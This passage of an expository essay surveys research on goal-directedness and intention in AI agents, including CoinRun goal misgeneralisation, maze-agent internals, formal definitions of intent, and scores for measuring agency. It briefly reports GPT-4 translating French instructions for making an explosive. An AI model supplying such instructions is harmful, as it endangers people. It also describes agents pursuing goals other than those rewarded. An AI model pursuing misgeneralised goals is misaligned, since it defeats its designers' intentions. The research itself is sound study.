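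Even the DRC agent remains partly unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box a few times, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how it decides when to switch. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes led the network to choose a worse plan for no apparent reason.

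## How to tell which outcome an agent intends

A planned route shows where an agent is going, but not always what it is going there for. If the treasure in the key-and-treasure game always stands in the same corner, an agent that pursues the treasure and an agent that heads for the corner make the same moves. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to move the treasure. The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game.

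### The coin and the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The player starts at the far left of the level, with a single coin at the far right and obstacles in between that kill on contact. The only reward comes from taking the coin, which also ends the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in new situations but uses it to pursue an outcome other than the rewarded one. The agents scored badly even though the reward correctly described what the researchers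 wanted. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat scored well by circling a lagoon because the reward was badly chosen.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had partly learned the right goal.

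Varying the coin's position during training largely corrected the error. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

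The original agent's goal is harder to identify. Its training produced both a policy and an estimate of value, and the two disagreed. The value estimate was highest at the end of the level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. If the agent had followed its value estimate, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran through all 114 times it got there. This makes it harder to infer an agent's desires from its value estimates, which would otherwise be the most obvious place to look.

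The result of the wall test fits an agent that tries to get as far right as possible, but it fits equally well an agent that has no destination and goes right wherever the way is clear. Moving the coin showed that the coin was not the goal, but not that the agent intended some other outcome.

In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key, so keys were only a means to a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen.

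### What training leaves open

Goals like these survive because they reduce the agent's reward very little during training. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese that gives a reward of 1, and the cheese lies in the top-left corner in 99% of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 per maze on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, so it may well produce one that comes this close.

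In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and let ε be the amount by which training may fall short of the best possible average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere scores well enough for training to accept it. The theorem does not predict which of the acceptable policies training will find.

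In the corner maze, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The figure was about the same in a game of keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is outside the corner, so these methods choose those levels more often. In the corner maze, they produced mice that went for the cheese even when only 1% of the underlying levels had it outside the corner. The methods failed when such levels were rarer still, or when their estimates of the best possible score were wrong.

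An agent can regularly choose one goal over another even when its training favours neither. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Both choices fitted its training equally well, but it went for the gem 89% of the time.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the others learned a second goal after the first. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 rounds per pair. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and modelled the chance of the agent choosing one object over another using only the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the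 more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

Agents that choose this consistently are not acting at random in unfamiliar settings. Their preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, so they were not simply pursuing the last goal they had learned. Shape mattered more than colour overall, although the agent with the yellow gem had gone by colour. An observer therefore can't easily predict what an agent will pursue from the rewarded object alone.

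### A marker for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a goal inside an agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent, a neural network, to reach cheese that was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of a maze. Mini and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the path to it split at some point from the path to the top-right corner.

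The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. In many of the others it went towards the corner. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy which it would do, using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. That distance mattered even when they allowed for the number of steps the agent would have to take. The agent therefore seems to have had two goals, and being near the cheese made it more likely to pursue the cheese.

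11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near its usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all eleven channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

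The agent's moves therefore depend on an internal marker for a place it may try to reach. On a belief–desire account, though, the marker looks more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire to get it. Another of the researchers' experiments supports this reading. They measured how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it could no longer see it. Adding the change a second time did not make the agent more likely to go for it. We would expect this if the change mainly carries information about the cheese. Whatever makes the agent go to the cheese may be elsewhere in the network.

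### Guaranteeing an outcome

Moving an object shows whether behaviour depends on it. The definition proposed by Ward and colleagues asks something more exact, which is whether the agent would still have had a reason to act as it did if the outcome had been certain anyway. Their informal version compares two actions, and their full version compares two policies. An agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y only if there is some other policy π′ for which

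EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y as under π)

EU stands for expected utility, the average amount of whatever the agent is trying to maximise. The left side is the expected utility when the agent follows its own policy, and the right side is the expected utility when it follows the other policy but the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have under its own. If the right side is at least as large, the agent would lose no expected utility by switching if those outcomes were guaranteed, so they were its reason for not switching.

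Suppose the agent's utility in the key-and-treasure game is the discounted reward, with γ = 0.9, so the learned route is worth 8.1. The other policy skips the key and goes straight to the door, which is worth 0 as the game stands because the door is locked. Suppose also that a chime sounds whenever the agent takes the key.

| What is certain to happen anyway | Value of skipping the key | Intended? |
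|---|---|---|
| The door is open | 9 | Yes |
| The chime sounds | 0 | No |
| The agent gets the treasure after three steps | 8.1 | Yes |

If the door were guaranteed to be open, the agent could skip the key and reach the treasure a step sooner, for a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. That is more than 8.1, so the agent intended the door to open. If the chime were guaranteed but the door were still locked, skipping the key would still be worth nothing, so the chime is a side effect. The agent causes both results by taking the key, and it could foresee both equally well. In the third row, the two values are equal, which is enough to meet the condition.

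The inequality alone is not enough. If both the chime and the open door were guaranteed, skipping the key would again be worth 9, and the chime would count as intended merely because it was in the set. Ward and colleagues therefore require the set to be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it satisfies the inequality. The open door satisfies it alone, so the minimal set leaves out the chime.

They allow sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons that are sufficient only together. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and she would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. She intends all three outcomes, but not the charity's newsletter that she also receives.

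The definition also applies to particular circumstances. For example, a spy might send false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a submarine never receives the signal but wanders into the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that. The minimality condition excludes such cases too.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that it believes it can influence. In a diagram of causes and effects, an intended outcome must also lie on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. The open door lies on such a path because the agent can't get the treasure without it, but the chime doesn't because it has no effect on the agent's utility. The definition therefore covers means as well as ends, and excludes side effects, even predictable ones.

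### Watching whether the agent adapts

Applying the inequality requires knowing what the agent is trying to maximise, and CoinRun shows that the training reward is not a reliable guide to this. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only the agent's behaviour. An observer intervenes in the game to guarantee the outcome. The agent intended that outcome if it then changes its policy and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have made it do so.

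They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly, at best.

They apply the definition to two CoinRun agents that behave alike on ordinary levels. The first had always found the coin at the end of the level, and it kept running to the end when the coin was elsewhere, even directly in front of it. Because it did not adapt, they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second had trained with coins in varied positions and stopped heading for the end when a coin lay in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

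The verdicts are plausible, but the experiments did not quite carry out the test. The test requires guaranteeing that the agent gets the coin whatever it does, but moving the coin only changes what the agent must do to get it. The experiments therefore show whether the agent's route depends on the coin's position, which is good evidence about its goal but does not fully satisfy the definition. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, so strictly the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

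### An earlier definition and its problems

Ward and colleagues built on a two-step definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The first step uses much the same test to find which variables an agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives or dies. The second identifies the intended result as the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent considers possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation therefore intends the patient to live, even if the patient dies.

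Ward and colleagues find two problems with the second step, which they illustrate with a program that recommends videos and scores higher the longer a person watches. The program scores highest when the person falls asleep with the app running, which the program can do nothing to bring about. Under the earlier definition, the program intends this outcome because it is the best one, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause, because that is only second best. Under the newer definition, the program intends the ordinary viewing but not the sleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related difficulty with their own definition, which implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, when it would be more natural to say that they hope to.

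Another difficulty is that both definitions compare what the agent did with a chosen set of alternatives, and different sets can lead to different verdicts. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job.

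The same thing happens in the key-and-treasure game. If the only alternative is to take the coin, guaranteeing an open door doesn't make that alternative any better, because the coin is still worth 1. Opening the door then no longer counts as intended, although getting the treasure does. Opening the door counts as intended, which is the natural answer, only if the alternatives include heading for the door without the key, a policy no sensible agent would follow while the door is locked.

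The minimality condition can also exclude an outcome the agent plainly pursues. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying is worth −1, good grades are worth 10, and the job that good grades lead to is worth another 10. Studying and getting both is therefore worth 19. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, so the job alone doesn't meet the condition. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades therefore meet the condition without the job, and the definition implies that the student doesn't intend to get the job. The newer definition has the same minimality condition and seems to give the same answer.

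Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes with the grades. The job and this feeling then form a minimal set, so the student now counts as intending the job. They accept that intention depends on how one models a situation. This is reasonable for a tool for analysing cases, but harder to accept for anyone who expects the definition to identify a fact about the student, whose mind is the same in both models.

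### Where the behavioural test can mislead

Both definitions treat an agent's conduct as a single decision. For a game-playing agent, that decision is the choice of a whole policy, which covers every move in every level. This works for asking what a way of playing is meant to achieve, but less well for an agent that changes course during play, like the Sokoban network that drops one route and adopts another. Both routes count as results of one choice made before the game began. Ward and colleagues leave the case of several separate decisions to future work.

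The behavioural test also requires the observer and the agent to understand the situation in the same way. In a case that both papers discuss, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. An observer who knows only that the victim was the uncle, and that Louis wanted him dead, could easily conclude by mistake that Louis ran him over intentionally.

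An agent can make the same kind of mistake as Louis. Suppose the chime had accompanied the key in every training game, and the network had learned to use the sound to detect whether the agent was holding the key. If an experimenter played the chime at the start, the agent might skip the key and walk into a locked door. The behavioural test would count the chime as intended because the agent adapted when the chime was guaranteed, even though the agent had only mistaken the sound for a sign that it had the key. The agent that tried to collect the keys in its own inventory suggests that such mistakes are a practical worry.

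Ward and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4, a language model. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn to make the explosive. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have revealed what the instructions were for or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. An intervention that guarantees an outcome can easily change something else.

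Finally, under this test, anything that adapts can count as having intentions. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this standard it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. This makes intention a matter of degree and requires a way to measure the fit, which goal-directedness scores are meant to provide.

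For the same reason, passing the test does not show that an agent looks ahead. An agent that only follows local rules will also skip the key when the door is open, provided its rule for open doors takes priority over its rule for keys. The test can show that behaviour responds to whether an outcome is already secure, the second of the four features that matter to accounts of intention. It gives little evidence of the third, a represented outcome that guides the move.

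### Whether a frozen network adapts

A trained network usually no longer learns, so it is doubtful whether it can adapt. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it knew its customers had changed.

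In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap. A mouse that has learned of the change will now go left. A mouse that doesn't know about it will keep going right.

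Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can take into account, from changes made afterwards, which it can't. For a frozen network, every change comes afterwards, so they conclude that its learned policy is generally not an agent. They do count the training process as an agent, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

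This use of "agent" is stricter than the usual one in reinforcement learning, and it casts doubt on the verdict about the second CoinRun agent. That agent's network was also frozen. When the coin moved, the agent changed its route by following the same policy, which already covered coins in many places.

One can defend the verdict by distinguishing the agent's rule from its behaviour. A frozen network's rule is fixed, but its behaviour can still change in response to anything it observes. If it has learned about both open and locked doors, it will leave the key when it can see that the door is open. A person can also adjust to circumstances in this way without a change of character. The frozen network fails to adapt only when the change is invisible or unlike anything in its training. If the key now jammed the door, the agent would go on taking it in game after game, while a person would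 soon stop. A frozen network with a memory might detect within a game that its actions have new effects, if its training had included such surprises.

These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. Suppose the engineers had trained the first CoinRun agent in a world where it received the coin's reward whatever it did. Training would not have favoured running right, so it would have produced a different policy. By the behavioural test, then, the training process intended the coin, but the finished network did not, because it ignores coins.

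The procedure that Kenton and colleagues propose for finding agents also has a technical weakness. It depends on a diagram with separate variables for the rules by which one thing affects another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues don't define what counts as such a rule, and that one can draw essentially the same situation with or without these variables. The procedure finds an agent in the diagram with the variables but not in the one without them.

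### The designer's goal

If the training process does the adapting, a sceptic can argue that any goal in the system belongs to the people who designed the training. They wanted coins collected, chose a reward to match, and built a tool to do it. A thermostat's purpose is to keep a room warm only because someone wanted a warm room, and perhaps an agent's purpose is to win only because its designers wanted it to win.

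*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition of intent to an algorithm's design, so an outcome is intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This may be useful for deciding who is responsible for a system, but it gives an odd description of CoinRun, because getting the coin counts as the intended outcome even when the agent runs straight past it.

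CoinRun is therefore evidence against the simplest form of the objection. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but neither fact predicts what the agent does once the coin has moved, whereas "it goes right" predicts this well. The preferences that Brown and Young measured are even clearer evidence, because their agents ranked objects that no one had asked them to compare. Training an agent on the same two goals in a different order could also change its ranking.

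The CoinRun agent dodged enemies and obstacles in unfamiliar levels and kept going right. It used its skills to move in the direction it had learned, as it would have used them to reach the coin. A sceptic can reply that products often fail to do what their designers wanted, and that a car that pulls to the left has no goal of turning left. But the car's fault doesn't adjust to circumstances as the agent's behaviour did, so "goal" is a more useful word for the agent than for the car, although a direction with no stopping place is a limited sort of goal. The maze agent is a better example, because its behaviour depended on an internal marker for a particular place, and the researchers could send it elsewhere by changing the marker.

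The agent's goal still came from its training, but that doesn't settle whose goal it is now. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. We still regard a hungry person's goal as their own, not evolution's. The comparison shows that a process can select a system for one result and produce a system that pursues another.

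The CoinRun experiment rules out the view that an agent's goal is always its designer's, but it can't show that a network pursues anything in the sense that people do. A more thorough sceptic denies that the agent has a goal at all. On that view, "it goes right" is only a convenient summary of what the network does.

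## Whether goal-directedness is in the agent or in the description

Two computer programs play noughts and crosses. Before each move, the first tries every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the move that does best against the opponent's best replies. The second looks up the position in a table and plays the move listed there. If the table lists the first program's choice for every position, the two programs will play identically in every game. Are both trying to win, or only the one that searches?

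The table can be very small. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 5,478 possible positions in tic-tac-toe, or 765 if rotations and mirror images are treated as the same. Most of these positions never arise when a program moves first and always opens in the centre, and Lomont proved that such a program needs only 22 entries to play perfectly. With 96 entries, a program can play perfectly from either side.

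Only the searching program seems to pursue a win, because it compares wins, draws and losses, while the table only pairs positions with moves. As with the emptied treasure chest, a change would reveal the difference. If a line of three now lost the game, the searching program could adapt at once and the table could not. Under the ordinary rules, though, no opponent could tell the programs apart. On Butlin's historical view, neither program has a goal, because neither learned anything, whereas on an interpretive account both are trying to win.

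### The intentional stance

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends the intentional stance, a way of predicting behaviour. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants. The observer could instead predict from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what the parts are for, assuming they work (the design stance), but both methods are slow for a chess program. An observer who assumes that the program wants to win can usually rule out about 90% of its legal moves.

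A useful assumption can still be false, so the success of the stance doesn't obviously show that the program wants anything. Dennett answers with an account of what makes a pattern real. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, but a short rule describes them all. If some dots break the rule, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still shorter than the full list, unless there are too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of it.

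Treating a system as having a goal can make its behaviour easier to predict. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid switches on or off depending on how many neighbouring cells are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, and so can play chess. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could look for White's best move instead, and would often be right with far less work. The goal need not be written anywhere in the cells. Dennett compares such regularities to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wings conform to without representing them.

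By this standard, "it plays to win" describes a real pattern in both noughts-and-crosses programs, but it saves little space, because a list of 22 positions and moves is not much longer than the rules of the game plus the statement that the program plays to win. A complete table for chess would be far too large to write out, and the same short statement would replace nearly all of it. How much space a goal description saves therefore depends on the game as well as the kind of program.

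The standard worry about the intentional stance is that it attributes desires too widely. One can predict a thermostat perfectly well by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. If that is enough for a desire, many other simple devices have desires too. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain in *Agents and Devices* why the thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so describing the thermostat by a goal has no advantage.

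They contrast this with a falling stone and with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. AlphaGo's policy network plays well even without search, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. This reply to the worry makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, which raises the question of how to measure it.

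### Three ways to measure it

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. Agent explanations say which goal the system is pursuing, and device explanations say how it reacts to its inputs. If both kinds start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed moves, and D is the average for the device explanations.

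In their tests, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanations, it is heading for one of the balloons and chooses a best move most of the time. Under the device explanations, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its route was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanations as under the device explanations. The probability that it was an agent was therefore 940/941, or about 0.999.

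The triangle took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps instead of 36, but it still almost certainly counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by any other means. When it ran in circles or followed walls, the probability that it was an agent was close to 0. For a hundred random moves, the probability was 0.08, since neither kind of explanation fitted them well.

The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. On one route, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. The agent explanations fitted this route far better than the device explanations if they allowed for a change of goal, but worse if they didn't. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

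*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also starts from Dennett, but it measures how much better one can predict an agent by assuming that it is maximising a given utility. The prediction has an adjustable setting β (beta) for how reliably the agent chooses well. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is

p(a | s) = exp(βU(a, s)) / Σ exp(βU(a′, s))

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions a′. With β at 0 the prediction is random play, and as β rises it approaches perfect play. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

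score = max over β of the average of [log p(a | s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, so the second term is the result of guessing at random. In a longer game, the gains from all the moves add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best setting is β = log 2, which predicts exactly that, and the score is

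0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One that goes the right way 60% of the time scores 0.02, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The paper's defence is that the score measures how unlikely a performance, good or bad, is to be accidental. It suggests adding a minus sign for readers who find this odd. For the same reason, the score falls when a goal becomes easier. In a test on a grid with a cliff, agents that played perfectly scored lower when more squares counted as the goal, because reaching one of them was weaker evidence that they were trying to.

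The measure also does not reliably separate means from ends. The paper proves that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate one, its behaviour must score at least as high for being directed at the intermediate outcome as at the final one. If the agent in the key-and-treasure game received the treasure whenever the door opened, it would score at least as high for wanting the door open as for wanting the treasure.

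A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try as hard as it can and still score 0.02. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's performance with what its own capabilities allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result that an agent with the same capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of what it can do, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged the agent's capabilities.

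Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements. Random choices give towers of 15 centimetres on average. An agent that could reach 17 if it measured carefully, but reaches only 16.5, scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A clumsier agent that could reach only 16, and does, scores 1. If an agent's capabilities allow nothing better than chance, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

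Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing language models on separate parts of a task, such as measuring one block. Most of the eight models they tested in 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Encouragement in the instructions helped only somewhat.

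Such a shortfall could still come from another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. The method also needs an agent that accepts different tasks, and researchers can't ask a Sokoban network to do one part of its job separately.

| Measure | Skilled agent | Weak agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
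| Orseau and colleagues: probability of being an agent | Close to 1 | Close to 1 if the goal is hard to reach by accident | 0.08 in their test |
| *Measuring Goal-Directedness*: gain in prediction | 0.69 for the perfect mouse | 0.02 for the mouse that is right 60% of the time | 0 |
| Everitt and colleagues: share of capability used | 1, or less if it doesn't use all its skill | 1 if it does its best | 0 if it could do better |

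The three scores measure different things, so an agent can score high on one and low on another without contradiction. None of them distinguishes the two noughts-and-crosses programs in ordinary play, because both play perfectly and make the same moves.

### Behaviour and beliefs on a grid

Looking inside the agent might distinguish cases that look the same from behaviour alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from fully open to maze-like, and the model made 3,000 attempts in all.

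The model chose well less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, a test similar to the one for a chain of habits in the key-and-treasure game. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

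A wrong move can still be aimed at the goal if the agent is mistaken about where things are. To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from its internal activity. The better probe was correct about 70% of the time. The maps were blurred, with several squares near the real goal marked as the goal, but the most likely position was less than two squares off on average.

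The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. This suggests that many of the errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Other results fit this explanation less well. If the maps showed what the model believed, its moves should have fitted the maps at least as well as they fitted the real grid. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the maps. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurred map to a single position for the agent and a single position for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fitted the maps better than they fitted the real grid. But more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right, so this is weak support for their explanation.

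The maps also became less accurate just before the model acted. Probes identified 75% of squares correctly before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards, while their accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may have been replacing information about the grid with a decision. A researcher who looked only at the last moment before the move would therefore find less evidence of a goal location.

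Finally, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from grids where the agent or goal stood elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the maps didn't affect the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. The study therefore doesn't show that the decoded maps guide the model's moves. In Sokoban agents, by contrast, researchers did redirect behaviour by editing the agents' stored plans.

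### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from an agent's behaviour or from what is inside it. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard's simplest case against behavioural measures is a mouse on a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible search. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives all such behaviour a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse counts as equally directed at cheese. But the score is easier to defend as a measure of the evidence that a mouse is directed at cheese, since its behaviour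 on this grid provides no such evidence.

Deciding how specifically to describe a goal is a harder problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger, and it may want it now or later. Researchers can always add a condition to make the description more specific, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. They have to choose which versions to compare before they can calculate anything.

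Other agents add a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects its rival to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the usual diagrams assume a single agent, and that methods for several agents quickly become too demanding to compute. This matters for games like chess, but a quantity that is too hard to compute can still have a definite value.

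They argue against internal measures because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, so a probe that finds the goal in one may miss it in another. A goal also doesn't have to be fully inside the agent. A mouse that has learned to find cheese might internally track only something yellow, in which case what makes cheese its goal would lie partly in its surroundings.

They support the first of these points with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about game-playing agents, because the networks sorted data and did not act, and the program read their fixed weights, not their activity while they worked. The maze and Sokoban experiments succeeded with agents that do act, but each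 required a separate investigation of a particular design, so they don't remove the problem that networks differ.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research which found that brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task, so the mice could reach the goal without representing it explicitly. A search for a stored goal could fail in such an animal even though its behaviour is plainly organised around one. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations.

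### What a relative score can settle

One can accept that every score is relative to a description and still hold that the score is objective. A train's speed is relative to a reference point, such as the track or another train, but once that is chosen, a measurement of the speed is either right or wrong. Likewise, the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the stated utility, and anyone who observes it for long enough will get that result, whatever their perspective.

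Descriptions of goals can also fail. In CoinRun, "it wants the coin" stopped predicting the agent's behaviour after researchers moved the coin. Changing the environment in this way can reduce the problem of granularity. For example, an experimenter can offer a mouse a yellow block to find out whether it is after cheese or anything yellow. Dennett thinks that more than one interpretation can be acceptable, but he insists that some are wrong. These can be recognised when their defenders have to attribute ever stranger beliefs to the agent to explain away the failures.

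This reply seems right, and it rules out the view that goals depend entirely on the observer, but it doesn't show that an agent has one correct goal. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett rejected the comparison because two interpretations, unlike two temperature scales, can make different predictions in important cases, even if their overall records are equally good. Someone using either interpretation would treat its failures as noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

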